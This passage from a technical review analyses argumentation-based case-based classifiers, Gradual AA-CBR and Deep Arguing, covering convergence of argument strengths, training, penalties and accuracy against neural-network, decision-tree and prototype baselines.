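| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

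P has a higher score than Q for the first three rounds, but Q has the higher score in the fourth. The longest chain runs from the new case through C, B and A to a target, so the full effect of suppressing C takes four rounds to reach that target. A program that stopped after three rounds would predict the wrong class, even though the graph is well behaved.

The new case also has to attack in every round. Gould and Toni describe the Deep Arguing training procedure as applying the irrelevance attacks once, before the other rounds. Read literally, this would let C return to 0.8 in the next round. In a graph without cycles, the new case would eventually have no effect, and every input would receive the same prediction. Their formal definition avoids this by treating the new case as an argument in the graph, so its attacks count in every round.

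### Graphs with cycles

Strengths may never settle in a graph with cycles. Suppose two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other with weight −1. In the first round, each loses 1 and falls to 0. In the second round, each one's attacker has strength 0, so both return to 1. They alternate between 1 and 0 forever, so their final strengths are undefined.

Mutual support can fail in a different way, by making strengths grow without limit. If the same two arguments support each other with weight +1, their strengths go from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. This cannot happen in the logistic version, where no strength exceeds 1.

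Potyka gives a condition that rules out such failures for the logistic version. The strengths settle if the largest absolute edge weight times the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument is less than 4. This follows from the logistic function's slope, which is never greater than 1/4. If the calculation is run from two different starting points, each round multiplies the gap between the runs by at most a quarter of the total incoming weight. The condition keeps this factor below 1, so the gap keeps shrinking and both runs approach the same result.

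The cutoff function has a slope of up to 1, so the same reasoning requires the incoming weights of each argument, ignoring their signs, to sum to less than 1, which is a much stricter condition. Gould and Toni do not state this condition, but it follows from Potyka's method. The mutual attack above has a sum of exactly 1 and does not settle, so the limit cannot be higher in general.

Potyka's limit for the logistic version is nearly as tight. In one example, three arguments have base scores of 0.5 and three have base scores of 0.4. Each argument attacks its own group, including itself, and supports the other group. With weights of 0.7, the product is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and after about 100 rounds the strengths alternate between two states. The strengths still fail to settle when the product is 4.02.

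These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, A has incoming weights of −0.8 and +0.4, whose absolute values sum to 1.2, yet the strengths settle because there are no cycles.

### Longer loops between cases

Neither weighted method lets two stored cases act on each other, so they cannot attack each other, but loops of three or more cases can form. In the earlier example of a loop of three Deep Arguing cases, each exceptionality value was 1/3.

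Suppose these three cases have different labels and base scores of 1, and nothing else acts on them. Each attacks the next in a loop with weight −1/3. Their strengths go from 1 to 0.67, 0.78 and 0.74, and settle at 0.75. The loop doesn't stop them from settling because its weights are small.

Deep Arguing's comparison rule limits the weights in every loop. The network produces a list of numbers for each case. At any one position in these lists, the numbers cannot fall at every step around a loop, because the loop ends where it started, so at least one comparison must go the other way. In a loop of *m* cases, the average exceptionality is at most 1 − 2/*m*, which is 1/3 for three cases and 0.8 for ten. A change in one case's strength is multiplied by all the weights in the loop before it returns to that case, and the product is always less than 0.14, so a single loop always settles. Gould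 and Toni do not give this result, but it follows from their formula. It does not guarantee that a whole graph will settle, because the effects of many overlapping loops can add up.

### Ways to make the strengths settle

One remedy is Potyka's continuous version, in which each strength moves smoothly towards the value that the update rule gives, instead of jumping there. A program approximates this by moving each strength only part of the way in each round. In the mutual attack, moving halfway takes both arguments from 1 to 0.5, where they stay because the update rule then gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

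The continuous version also settles in Potyka's example with six arguments. When Potyka published the logistic version, nobody had proved that such continuous versions always work, though no graph was known on which they failed. In the cutoff version, however, the strengths of two arguments that support each other with weight +1 still grow without limit. A graph may also have more than one possible result. In the mutual attack, strengths of 1 and 0 would be just as stable as 0.5 and 0.5, so the outcome depends on where the calculation starts.

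Another remedy is to limit how far arguments can influence one another. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that no rule of this two-part type that adds up all the attackers and supporters settles on every graph. They also present three rules that do, by counting only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter and limiting their effect.

Potyka's 2018 report shows the drawback of this. Under one of these rules, no strength can move more than 0.25 from its base score. An argument with a base score of 0.9 ends at 0.862 whether it has one attacker with the same base score or a hundred. Under quadratic energy, which offers no such guarantee, it falls to 0.498 with one attacker and 0.001 with a hundred. A classifier needs strengths to move further than the first rule allows, because a new case must be able to cancel the effect of stored cases that do not apply to it.

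More recent results follow the same pattern. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* introduces a rule that keeps strengths between 0 and 1 by cutting them off at both ends. A constant *γ* controls how much attackers and supporters count. If no argument has more than *d* of them, the strengths settle under a smooth approximation of the rule whenever *γ* is less than 1/*d* in one version, or 2/(3*d*) in another.

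The paper also reports tests of its rules with *γ* = 1, which never meets these conditions if the graph has any edges. On 3,000 benchmark graphs of 100 to 3,000 arguments, the strengths still settled at least 95% of the time. Failure to settle therefore seems uncommon in practice, although these graphs did not come from trained classifiers.

Another theorem in the paper states that the strengths settle for any positive *γ* if no argument belongs to more than one cycle. This is too strong. Two arguments that attack each other belong to only one cycle, but if both have base scores of 1 and *γ* = 3, their strengths keep switching between approximately 1 and 0.

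*GRASP* (2026) proves something similar for a rule that ranks arguments in attack graphs. The calculation reaches the same result from any permitted starting point if the two parameters that control the effects of attack and defence are small enough. They have to be smaller when the total weight on any one argument is larger.

None of these results guarantees that the strengths will settle in a trained Deep Arguing or Gradual AA-CBR graph. Avoiding cycles is more promising, and *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) describes the absence of cycles as a common assumption in the field. Deep Arguing discourages cycles during training and stops after a fixed number of rounds in case some remain.

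Stopping in this way always produces strengths, but they may depend on the number of rounds. If the two arguments in the mutual attack had weights of −0.9 instead of −1, their strengths would eventually settle at 0.53, but both would be 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.38 after eleven.

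## Training the graph

Both weighted methods learn by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The program classifies a training case, measures the error, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Training changes only how the program compares cases and how much each one counts, not the stored cases or their labels.

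### From a wrong prediction to a correction

In the first contest of the worked example, target P had a strength of 0.12 and target Q had 0.40. Suppose the correct class was P. Both methods turn the strengths into shares with softmax and measure the error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's share. P's share is 0.43, so the loss is −ln 0.43, or about 0.84.

The program then works backwards from the targets, calculating how fast the loss would change if each strength rose:

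- Target P: −0.57, so a stronger P means a lower loss.
- Target Q: +0.57.
- A: −1.14, because A supports P and attacks Q, both with full weight.
- B: +1.59, because B attacks P and A and slightly supports Q.

The largest correction is therefore to B. If its base score fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the targets would tie at 0.30 and the loss would fall to 0.69. The feature extractor supplies the base scores and the comparisons used to compute the edge weights, so the program also calculates corrections to the extractor's parameters. All cases share these parameters, so a correction for one input can worsen the prediction for another.

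C's base score receives no correction, because the new case's attack took C's total to −0.2 and the cutoff turned this into 0. A slightly higher base score would still give 0. The weight of C's attack on B receives no correction either, because the program multiplies that weight by C's strength, which is 0. Yet C would have won the contest for P if it had kept its strength. If both targets fall below the cutoff, the classification error produces no correction at all.

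Training with cross-entropy also pushes the correct target's strength above 1. With ten classes, a strength of 1 for the correct target and 0 for the others gives the correct class a softmax probability of only 23%, so the loss keeps falling as that strength increases.

### Training Gradual AA-CBR

In Gradual AA-CBR, every training case is an argument in the graph and also serves as an input. On each pass through the data, the program builds the graph, then takes each training case in turn as the new case, computes the target strengths and updates the parameters. Gould and Toni minimise

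loss = cross-entropy + *γ* × rank(*A*)

where *A* is the matrix of edge weights and *γ* was 0.005 in the experiments. The rank is the number of rows that one cannot produce by scaling and adding other rows. It is low when many arguments have similar patterns of edges, and Gould and Toni use the penalty to encourage well-defined groups in which the most important arguments are highly connected. However, a graph with no edges has the lowest rank of all.

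The rank is also a whole number that small adjustments usually leave unchanged, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. A common substitute is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which responds to small changes. Gould and Toni do not say whether they used a substitute, but they report that penalising attacks and supports separately made training more stable.

Keeping only the stronger of two opposed edges can change the graph abruptly. If two cases with different labels have almost the same score, one attacks the other with a weight between about −0.25 and −0.5, depending on how many cases lie between them. A tiny change in the parameters can reverse the attack. The gradient doesn't reflect this possible reversal because it describes only the edge that the program kept. Deep Arguing's one-way comparison avoids the jump because the exceptionality falls to 0 before the direction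 changes.

### Collapse onto one class

Whether Gradual AA-CBR learns anything depends heavily on its random starting parameters. Gould and Toni report that it learned from 79% of starting points on Iris, 16% on Breast Cancer (measurements of 569 tumours, malignant or benign) and 11% on Glioma (839 brain tumours, low or high grade). They do not say how many starting points they tried or what counted as learning, and the test scores they publish are the best they observed.

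A user can use validation data to detect a failed run and then start again, so the sensitivity mainly adds training time. If the attempts are independent, a 95% chance of at least one success requires two attempts on Iris, 18 on Breast Cancer and 26 on Glioma. Each Glioma run made 6,000 passes through the training data.

Gould and Toni attribute the failures to the model's initial state. An untrained neural network usually predicts each class about equally often, whereas an untrained Gradual AA-CBR typically predicts the same class for every input. Training can then get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. They expect the problem to get worse with more features.

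The formulas may partly explain this start. Before comparing two cases, the program multiplies the difference between their scores by *T* = 0.05. A new case therefore attacks a stored case with a weight of −0.475 if the stored case scores 2 points lower, and −0.525 if it scores 2 points higher. If the scores are only a few points apart at the start, every new case weakens all the stored cases by nearly the same proportion, and the same target tends to win each time.

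Gould and Toni attribute an increase in the success rate on Iris to a standard method of scaling the random starting weights, the supports between cases, the rank penalty, and tuning the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of passes. They do not report how much each contributed.

The collapse appeared again when Gradual AA-CBR served as a baseline for Deep Arguing, this time with a small neural network producing the single score. On Glioma, the baseline's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores of the classes) was 34% over five starts, close to the 33% from always predicting the same class when two classes are equally common. This is not surprising, because at a success rate of 11%, all five starts would fail more than half the time.

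In Deep Arguing, Gould and Toni list several possible causes: feature extractors that are too small, the single score per case, the large casebase, the products in the minimality rule, and cycles. They say any one of these might be enough. Two-way cycles seem an unlikely cause, since the 2025 method deletes one edge from each opposed pair.

### Memory and the choice of cases

Gradual AA-CBR failed to run on the other five tabular datasets in that comparison. Gould and Toni list these runs as timeouts in their results table, but in their appendix they attribute the failures to a lack of memory. The program stores the edges as a matrix with a row and a column for every case, so doubling the number of cases quadruples the size of the matrix.

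Chess, the smallest of the five datasets, has 28,056 positions. With 64% of them in the training set, the matrix would have about 322 million four-byte entries and take up 1.3 gigabytes. Training requires several matrices of this size at once. Applying the minimality rule is even more demanding, because every case is a possible intermediate for every pair, which gives nearly six trillion combinations.

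Deep Arguing keeps only five cases per class. Chess has 18 classes, so its graph has 90 cases and 18 targets, and the matrix has fewer than 12,000 entries. Before training, the program groups the training data with *k*-means clustering and stores the example nearest the centre of each cluster. The arguments are therefore real training examples, unlike the averages in the slot-attention system. All the other training cases still serve as inputs, so they influence the parameters without appearing in the graph.

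The program selects which cases to store before training begins, so classification errors cannot change the selection. Gould and Toni do not say whether they clustered the raw inputs or features extracted from them. This matters for photographs, since clusters of raw pixels may reflect little more than background colour.

*k*-means also favours typical examples, whereas the argument graph is meant to represent exceptions. cAA-CBR does nearly the opposite and stores the cases that its graph gets wrong. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, which uses slot attention, attributes the variation between its runs to the random starting positions of its cluster centres. It suggests choosing representative cases with the later argumentation in mind, which Deep Arguing does not do.

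### From products to a smooth minimum

Gradual AA-CBR's minimality rule multiplies one factor for every possible intermediate case. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), a study of how logical rules behave during gradient training, explains why long products make training difficult. The gradient for each factor is the product of all the others, so it shrinks as the number of factors grows. With enough small factors, the computer rounds the product to zero.

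The effect is severe at the start of training. If all the scores are close together, strict exceptionality is about 0.25 for every pair, and each intermediate case multiplies a support by 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94. With the 364 training cases of Breast Cancer, the product is less than one ten-billionth. The supports then have almost no weight or gradient. Attacks keep a weight of about −0.25, because the part of the formula for equally exceptional cases is not in the product.

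Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum and remove the problem, but *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* recommends this only when no later step needs the original value, and here the value becomes part of an edge weight.

A minimum does not shrink with the number of intermediate cases, but its gradient goes entirely to the smallest value. *sLTN* (2026) describes the resulting learning signal as sparse. Deep Arguing's smooth approximation shares the gradient among the values closest to the minimum. Suppose that three intermediate cases have the values 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90, where a lower value means that a case lies more fully between the other two:

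| Rule | Gradient for 0.50 | Gradient for 0.52 | Gradient for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth minimum, *t* = 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.31 | almost 0 |

Adding fifty more intermediate cases, each with a value of 0.90, would shrink the product's gradients by a factor of nearly 200 but barely change the smooth minimum's gradients.

Deep Arguing smooths only the minimum over the intermediate cases and keeps the two-way minimums in the formula exact. For example, an edge weight responds to either the exceptionality of its source over its target or the intermediate cases, but never both at once.

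The approximation can also give an edge the wrong sign. If ten cases lie fully between two others, the exact minimum is 0, but the formula gives −0.025 × log 10, or about −0.06. A support then becomes a weak attack, and vice versa. Replacing negative results with 0 would prevent this, but Gould and Toni do not mention doing so.

The sharpness constant *α* also restricts the gradient on CIFAR-10. It is set to 1,000 there, so the comparison has a slope of 500 when two feature values are equal, but only about 0.000004 when they differ by 0.02. Training can therefore adjust the ordering only where two images have nearly equal values for a feature. For Glioma, where *α* is 10, the slope at a difference of 0.02 is still about 5.

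### A fixed number of rounds

Deep Arguing runs for a fixed number of rounds, from 5 on Glioma to 90 on Chess. The limit guards against cycles. Gould and Toni also want it to reduce vanishing gradients, since each extra round multiplies the gradient by more edge weights, most of them below 1.

The limit affects datasets differently. The Glioma graph has ten stored cases, so a chain of arguments could be longer than five steps, and the program might stop before the strengths settle. The graph for Adult (census records used to predict whether a person's income is high) also has ten stored cases, but the program runs it for 65 rounds, far more than it needs if the graph has no cycles.

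To save time, the program builds the graph of stored cases once for each batch of inputs and handles the whole batch together. The definition of the method requires every round to compute

*s* ← max(0, *b* + *u* + *W* *s*)

where *s* holds the strengths of the stored cases and targets, *b* their base scores, *u* the effect of the new case's attacks, and *W* the edge weights. Gould and Toni's description of the batched computation includes *u* only in the first round. They reason that nothing acts on the new case, so one step is enough to apply its effect. It is true that the program needs to calculate *u* only once, but it must then add it in every round.

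The results suggest that the program is right and the description of it is wrong. Without cycles, the longest chain in the Adult graph has ten steps, so after eleven rounds the strengths no longer depend on their starting values. A program that dropped the attacks after the first of 65 rounds would predict the same class for everyone, which cannot produce the macro F1 of 79% that Gould and Toni report. Remaining cycles could preserve some trace of the input, but it is much more likely that the program keeps applying the attacks after the first round. The paper gives no link to the code, which would show whether it does.

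### The penalties in Deep Arguing

The full loss adds four penalties to the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + *λ*₁*L*(targets) + *λ*₂*L*(cycles) + *λ*₃*L*(density of stored edges) + *λ*₄*L*(density of new attacks)

For datasets whose classes differ in size, the cross-entropy also gives more weight to errors on rare classes. With two classes that make up 10% and 90% of the data, an error on the rare class counts three times as much as one on the common class. This should make the classifier less likely to predict the common class for every case.

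The target penalty pushes every stored case above the targets in the ordering:

*L*(targets) = average of (1 − *e*(case, target))² + average of *e*(target, case)²

Both parts are necessary. If a case is below the targets, *e*(case, target) is 0 and stays there under small changes, so the left-hand part provides no gradient. The right-hand part then pushes the case up to the targets' level. Above that level, the left-hand part provides the gradient instead.

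The cycle penalty comes from Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, who wanted to learn graphs without cycles by gradient descent. Checking for cycles normally gives a yes-or-no answer, which has no gradient. They replaced it with a smooth quantity:

*L*(cycles) = tr(e^(*A*∘*A*)) − *n*

Here *A*∘*A* is the matrix of squared edge weights, and *n* is the number of arguments. Squaring stops attacks and supports from cancelling out. The trace (tr, the sum of the diagonal) of this matrix's *k*th power adds up all the routes of length *k* that return to their starting point. The matrix exponential combines routes of every length, dividing those of length *k* by *k*! to keep the numbers manageable. Zheng and colleagues prove that the result is 0 exactly when the graph has no cycles.

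The density penalty is the sum of the absolute edge weights divided by *n*. It pushes the weights of unimportant edges towards 0. Applying it to the new case's attacks works against the classifier to some extent, because the classifier can give different inputs different predictions only through those attacks.

The table shows the coefficient that weighted each penalty. The target penalty's coefficient was 1 for every dataset. A dash means that Gould and Toni list no value.

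| Dataset | Cycles | Density of stored edges | Density of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Bank, Glioma | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Covertype | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Higgs | 0.00001 | 0.01 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The cycle penalty looks too weak to have much effect on most of these datasets. A loop of three cases with weights of 1/3 has a penalty of about 0.0007. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it adds 0.00000007 to the loss, and even 5,000 separate loops like this would add only 0.0003. Gould and Toni keep the coefficient fixed and do not report how many cycles their trained graphs contain. Zheng and colleagues instead increase the penalty on cycles step by step until almost none remain, and then delete the smallest weights.

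### Image features and computing cost

For CIFAR-10, Gould and Toni first trained the image network, a ResNet, to classify the photographs in the ordinary way, with 200 passes through the data. They then removed its last layer, froze the rest, and trained with the graph for five passes. In this stage, the classification error changed only the small networks that compute base scores and comparisons. They chose this method because it was faster, but it meant that the graph started from features that already separated the classes well. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of handwritten digits and clothing), they trained the image network and the graph together.

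The final training and evaluation runs on all nine datasets took four hours on two desktop computers, each with a single graphics card. Finding the settings took 72 hours of automated search and 16 hours of manual tuning by one person. Besides the usual settings of a neural network, a user has to choose the number of clusters, the number of rounds, *α*, *t* and the four penalty coefficients.

### Which changes made the difference

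Deep Arguing seems to have fixed the collapse. Gould and Toni ran it from five starting points on each dataset, and the standard deviation of its macro F1 was never much above two percentage points. A single collapsed run on Glioma would have made that standard deviation many times larger.

It is unclear which change was responsible, because Gould and Toni introduced several together in Deep Arguing: a larger feature extractor, a smaller casebase, comparisons over many features, a different minimality rule and new penalties. They write that constraints on the graph's structure improve both predictive performance and interpretability, but they report no run without those constraints. The density penalty was already off for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it cannot have contributed there. Switching off each penalty in turn, and running the old product rule with five cases per class, would show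 what each change contributes. These tests would be practical, since the whole set of final runs took four hours.

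## How accurate the classifiers are

On most of the datasets that Gould and Toni tried, both weighted methods score close to an ordinary neural network. But the networks used for comparison were either very simple or scored well below published results, so a close score is weaker evidence of the methods' accuracy than it seems.

### Gradual AA-CBR on four small datasets

Gould and Toni compared Gradual AA-CBR with a neural network with no hidden layers. On the Mushroom and Glioma datasets, where they used only yes-or-no features, they also ran AA-CBR and ANNA, which first selects features with an autoencoder. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

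| Dataset | Test examples | AA-CBR | ANNA | One-layer network | Gradual AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 7,874 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Glioma | 114 (as stated) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 114 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Iris | 30 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Three of the test sets are so small that the differences in accuracy amount to only a few examples. The network classified four more tumours correctly on Breast Cancer, Gradual AA-CBR classified one more correctly on Glioma, and each made one mistake on Iris. The results for Gradual AA-CBR are also from its best runs, and it usually failed to learn on Glioma and Breast Cancer. If Gould and Toni picked the best run by its test score, these figures are somewhat too high.

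With two classes, a network without hidden layers is equivalent to logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts one class above a threshold and the other below it. Gradual AA-CBR also reduces each input to a single weighted sum, so on the three two-class datasets the models differ only in how they divide up the range of that sum, and their accuracy should be similar. On Glioma, the network has only 21 feature weights and a constant, which are easier to read than a graph of several hundred cases, so Gould and Toni's description of it as uninterpretable is hard to accept.

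AA-CBR did much worse on Mushroom. Averaged over the two classes, its recall was 0.50 and its precision was 0.24, which is what a program gets by predicting the same class for every mushroom. The encoding is probably the cause. As Cocarascu and colleagues describe the data, each mushroom has one value for each of 22 attributes, and each possible value becomes a yes-or-no feature. Every mushroom therefore has exactly 22 features, and none can have all of another's features plus one more. This means that no past case can attack another, and the new case attacks every past case that is not identical to it, so AA-CBR returns the default outcome.

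ANNA avoids this problem because it keeps only some of the features, and some mushrooms have more of those than others. It reached an accuracy of 0.84 with 200 training examples. In its developers' tests, which used at least 5,000 examples, its F1 score was above 0.95. Gradual AA-CBR seems to need much less data than ANNA on Mushroom, but so does logistic regression.

### Deep Arguing on nine datasets

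Gould and Toni tested Deep Arguing on six tabular datasets, from Glioma with 839 examples to Higgs (particle-physics data) with 11 million, and on three image datasets. They used a dataset's own test set if it had one and otherwise held out 20% of the data. The plain network had the same feature extractor as Deep Arguing, followed by a single layer that scores the classes. The table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over five random starts, with the standard deviation after the ±. The last column gives the averages for a decision tree, without standard deviations.

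| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Plain network | Difference | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 75.93 ± 2.06 | 82.42 ± 1.33 | −6.49 | 56.54 |
| Higgs | 76.65 ± 0.17 | 77.89 ± 0.03 | −1.24 | 70.37 |
| Bank | 76.81 ± 0.40 | 77.36 ± 0.44 | −0.55 | 72.27 |
| Adult | 78.78 ± 0.75 | 79.01 ± 0.45 | −0.23 | 78.06 |
| Covertype | 67.05 ± 0.24 | 67.28 ± 0.55 | −0.23 | 54.16 |
| Glioma | 82.33 ± 1.91 | 81.39 ± 1.76 | +0.94 | 82.02 |
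| CIFAR-10 | 83.95 ± 0.21 | 82.69 ± 0.41 | +1.26 | – |
| MNIST | 96.30 ± 1.22 | 93.52 ± 4.80 | +2.78 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.83 ± 1.04 | 81.41 ± 5.35 | +3.42 | – |

Deep Arguing's deficits on Chess and Higgs and its lead on CIFAR-10 are too large for the choice of random start to explain. Its two biggest leads, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, are less certain because the plain network's scores there varied so much. On MNIST, four runs at 96% and one at 84% would give roughly the published average and spread. In that case, one bad run of the plain network would account for nearly all of Deep Arguing's lead.

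Gould and Toni call Chess particularly difficult but do not explain why the graph falls behind on it. They report no results with more than five stored cases per class, so it is unclear whether a larger casebase would close the gap.

Besides adding the graph, Deep Arguing passes the extracted features through two more small networks, one for base scores and one for comparing cases. Based on the layer sizes that Gould and Toni list, the MNIST version has about 61,000 parameters, while the plain network has about 28,000. The extra layers may account for some of the lead, and a plain network of the same total size would have shown how much.

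Gould and Toni chose training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, to suit Deep Arguing, and also used them for the plain networks wherever they applied. Tuning the settings separately for each plain network would have been fairer, and might have removed the bad runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### Two results for Glioma

Gradual AA-CBR's macro F1 on Glioma is 86% in the 2025 paper but 34.1% in the 2026 one, where it is a baseline. Differences in the data can explain only a little of this drop. The 2025 experiment left out age and race because AA-CBR and ANNA need yes-or-no features, while the 2026 paper lists all 23 features. But the neural networks scored 85% in 2025 and 81.4% in 2026, so neither version of the data is much harder than the other.

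The two figures probably differ mainly because the first comes from the best run and the second is an average of five runs. Those five runs had a standard deviation of only 1.06 points, so all of them must have failed, as most starts on Glioma did in 2025.

The training also differed. In 2025, Gould and Toni trained the model for 6,000 passes with a learning rate of 0.02. In 2026, they replaced the weighted sum of features with a small neural network and used Deep Arguing's training set-up, which on Glioma has 32 passes and a learning rate of 0.003. If the baseline used both of these settings, it was trained for about 0.5% as many passes as the original. Gould and Toni report that the older method failed even with a larger network, but they give no result for the original settings.

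The 34.1% is therefore the result without restarts, and possibly with too little training. Someone who restarted the program until the validation score was good would probably get much closer to 0.86. That is slightly above Deep Arguing's 82.3%, but the test sets differ, so it is unclear which method is more accurate on Glioma after a successful run.

The description of the 2025 experiment also contains an error. It gives 364 training, 91 validation and 114 test examples for Glioma, a total of 569, but Glioma has 839 examples. The paper gives the same three numbers for Breast Cancer, which does have 569 examples, so somebody most likely copied them from one description to the other. The Breast Cancer and Iris splits are both 64%, 16% and 20%. The same split would give Glioma a test set of about 168, and Gradual AA-CBR's lead over the one-layer network would then be between one and three patients.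 The other possibility is that the experiment left out 270 patients and the paper doesn't mention it.

### Published results on the same images

The image datasets have long been standard benchmarks, so readers can easily check how good the plain networks were. Because the classes in all three test sets are equal or nearly equal in size, macro F1 and accuracy should be close enough for a rough comparison.

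On CIFAR-10, Gould and Toni used a 32-layer ResNet. The plain network in the Deep Arguing paper reached an accuracy of 82.7%. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, reports an error of 7.51% for the 32-layer version, or an accuracy of about 92.5%. The two training recipes are similar in most respects, but the 2015 one also used data augmentation, shifting and mirroring the training images at random, which Gould and Toni do not mention doing. Augmentation makes a large difference. For another ResNet, *FractalNet* (2016) lists errors of 13.63% without it and 6.41% with it. Gould and Toni also held back a fifth of the training images for validation, which would lower the score a little further.

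MNIST is a much easier dataset, and 93.5% is a poor result for a convolutional network, the usual type of network for images. *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (2017) reports an error rate of 0.77% on MNIST for a network with four convolutional layers. Deep Arguing's score of 96.3% corresponds to nearly five times as many mistakes.

On Fashion-MNIST, much simpler methods do about as well as Deep Arguing. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an accuracy of 85.4% for a nearest-neighbours classifier that compares raw pixels, and 84.2% for logistic regression. Deep Arguing scored 84.8%, and the plain network 81.4%. Deep Arguing's close score is impressive in one way, because its graph holds only 50 training images, while the nearest-neighbours classifier could search all 60,000. But Deep Arguing also learned its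 features from 48,000 images, and good features should give it a clear advantage over raw pixels.

The comparison still has some value despite its weak baseline. Gould and Toni wanted to know what happens when an argument graph replaces the last layer of a network, so it makes sense to give both models the same feature extractor. Better training would probably improve both, but it is harder to predict whether they would still perform similarly. At 99% accuracy, the remaining mistakes are mostly unusual images, and five stored cases per class may not be enough to classify them correctly.

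### Prototype networks and nearest neighbours

The most relevant competitor missing from the comparisons is the prototype network, another neural classifier that explains its predictions with examples. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one that compresses each image into 40 numbers and measures its distance to 15 learned prototypes. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these distances. Training pushes every prototype close to at least one training image, and a decoder turns the prototypes into pictures.

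The table compares accuracy on the image datasets, except in the Deep Arguing paper's two columns, which give macro F1. Li and colleagues trained the published convolutional network for MNIST as a comparison. They quote the Fashion-MNIST range for networks of similar complexity to theirs. The CIFAR-10 figure is for the 32-layer ResNet of 2015.

| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Plain network in the same paper | Published convolutional network | Prototype network |
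|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8% | 81.4% | 87.6–92.5% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 82.7% | 92.5% | – |

Li and colleagues also trained a version of their network with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. Its accuracy on MNIST was 99.24%, against 99.22% with prototypes, so the explanations barely lowered accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a similar tie at 94% or 96% would be, because both networks were highly accurate. They trained for 1,500 passes with randomly distorted images, while Deep Arguing trained for ten passes. But *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness* (2022) also reached 99.22%, with 20 prototypes and only 50 passes.

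A prototype network has no attacks or supports between its examples, so it cannot show one case acting as an exception to another. If showing exceptions is the advantage of an argument graph, Gould and Toni need to show either that the graph is about as accurate as a prototype network or that its explanations are worth the loss in accuracy.

An even simpler test would separate the graph's contribution from that of the features by using the same trained feature extractor and 50 stored images, but giving each new image the label of the nearest stored one. If this scored 84% on CIFAR-10, the attacks and supports would add nothing to accuracy, whereas a score of 75% would show that they improve it. Neither of Gould and Toni's papers includes a nearest-neighbours baseline, although it is the obvious alternative for a method based on cases.

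### Decision trees

For the tabular datasets, Gould and Toni conclude that both Deep Arguing and the plain networks considerably outperform decision trees. That is true of Chess, Covertype, Higgs and Bank. On Adult, the tree is less than a point behind both, and on Glioma it is slightly ahead of the plain network. (The standard deviation printed for the Covertype tree is 190.16, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 100.)

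The trees were limited to ten levels, so each could have at most 1,024 leaves. The stated reason is that this already exceeds the number of cases in a Deep Arguing explanation, which makes the comparison of complexity generous to the tree. But a tree's nodes are the whole model, whereas Deep Arguing also uses a neural network. On Covertype, its graph has 35 stored cases and its networks have about 240,000 parameters, while the tree has to sort several hundred thousand training examples into at most 1,024 leaves. The limit is reasonable for testing how accurate a readable tree can be, but it probably understates the accuracy of trees on the larger datasets.

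A single tree is also a weak baseline. Gradient boosting, a standard choice for tabular data, builds many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Even on the images of Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues report 88.0% accuracy for gradient boosting and 79.8% for their best single tree. Gould and Toni did not test gradient boosting on any tabular dataset. Their results therefore show that using the graph loses little accuracy compared with one particular network, but not whether either model is a good choice for the task.

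### A related test from Utrecht

No group outside Imperial seems to have published a replication of either experiment. The closest thing is a test of a different classifier, AF-CBA, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, August 2026). AF-CBA is based on Prakken and Ratsma's exchange of precedents and objections, which was originally a way of justifying another model's predictions. Prakken helped to invent the method, so this test is not neutral either.

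For each new case, the program checks whether it can defend each possible outcome with precedents. If it can defend only one, it predicts that one. If it can defend both or neither, it predicts the more common outcome. The table gives average macro F1 over five rounds of cross-validation for the version that did better on most datasets. The last column shows how often the program could defend exactly one outcome.

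| Dataset | AF-CBA | Decision tree | Random forest | One outcome defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 86% |
| Churn | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Terrorist incidents (suicide attack or not) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 76% |
| COMPAS | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 14% |

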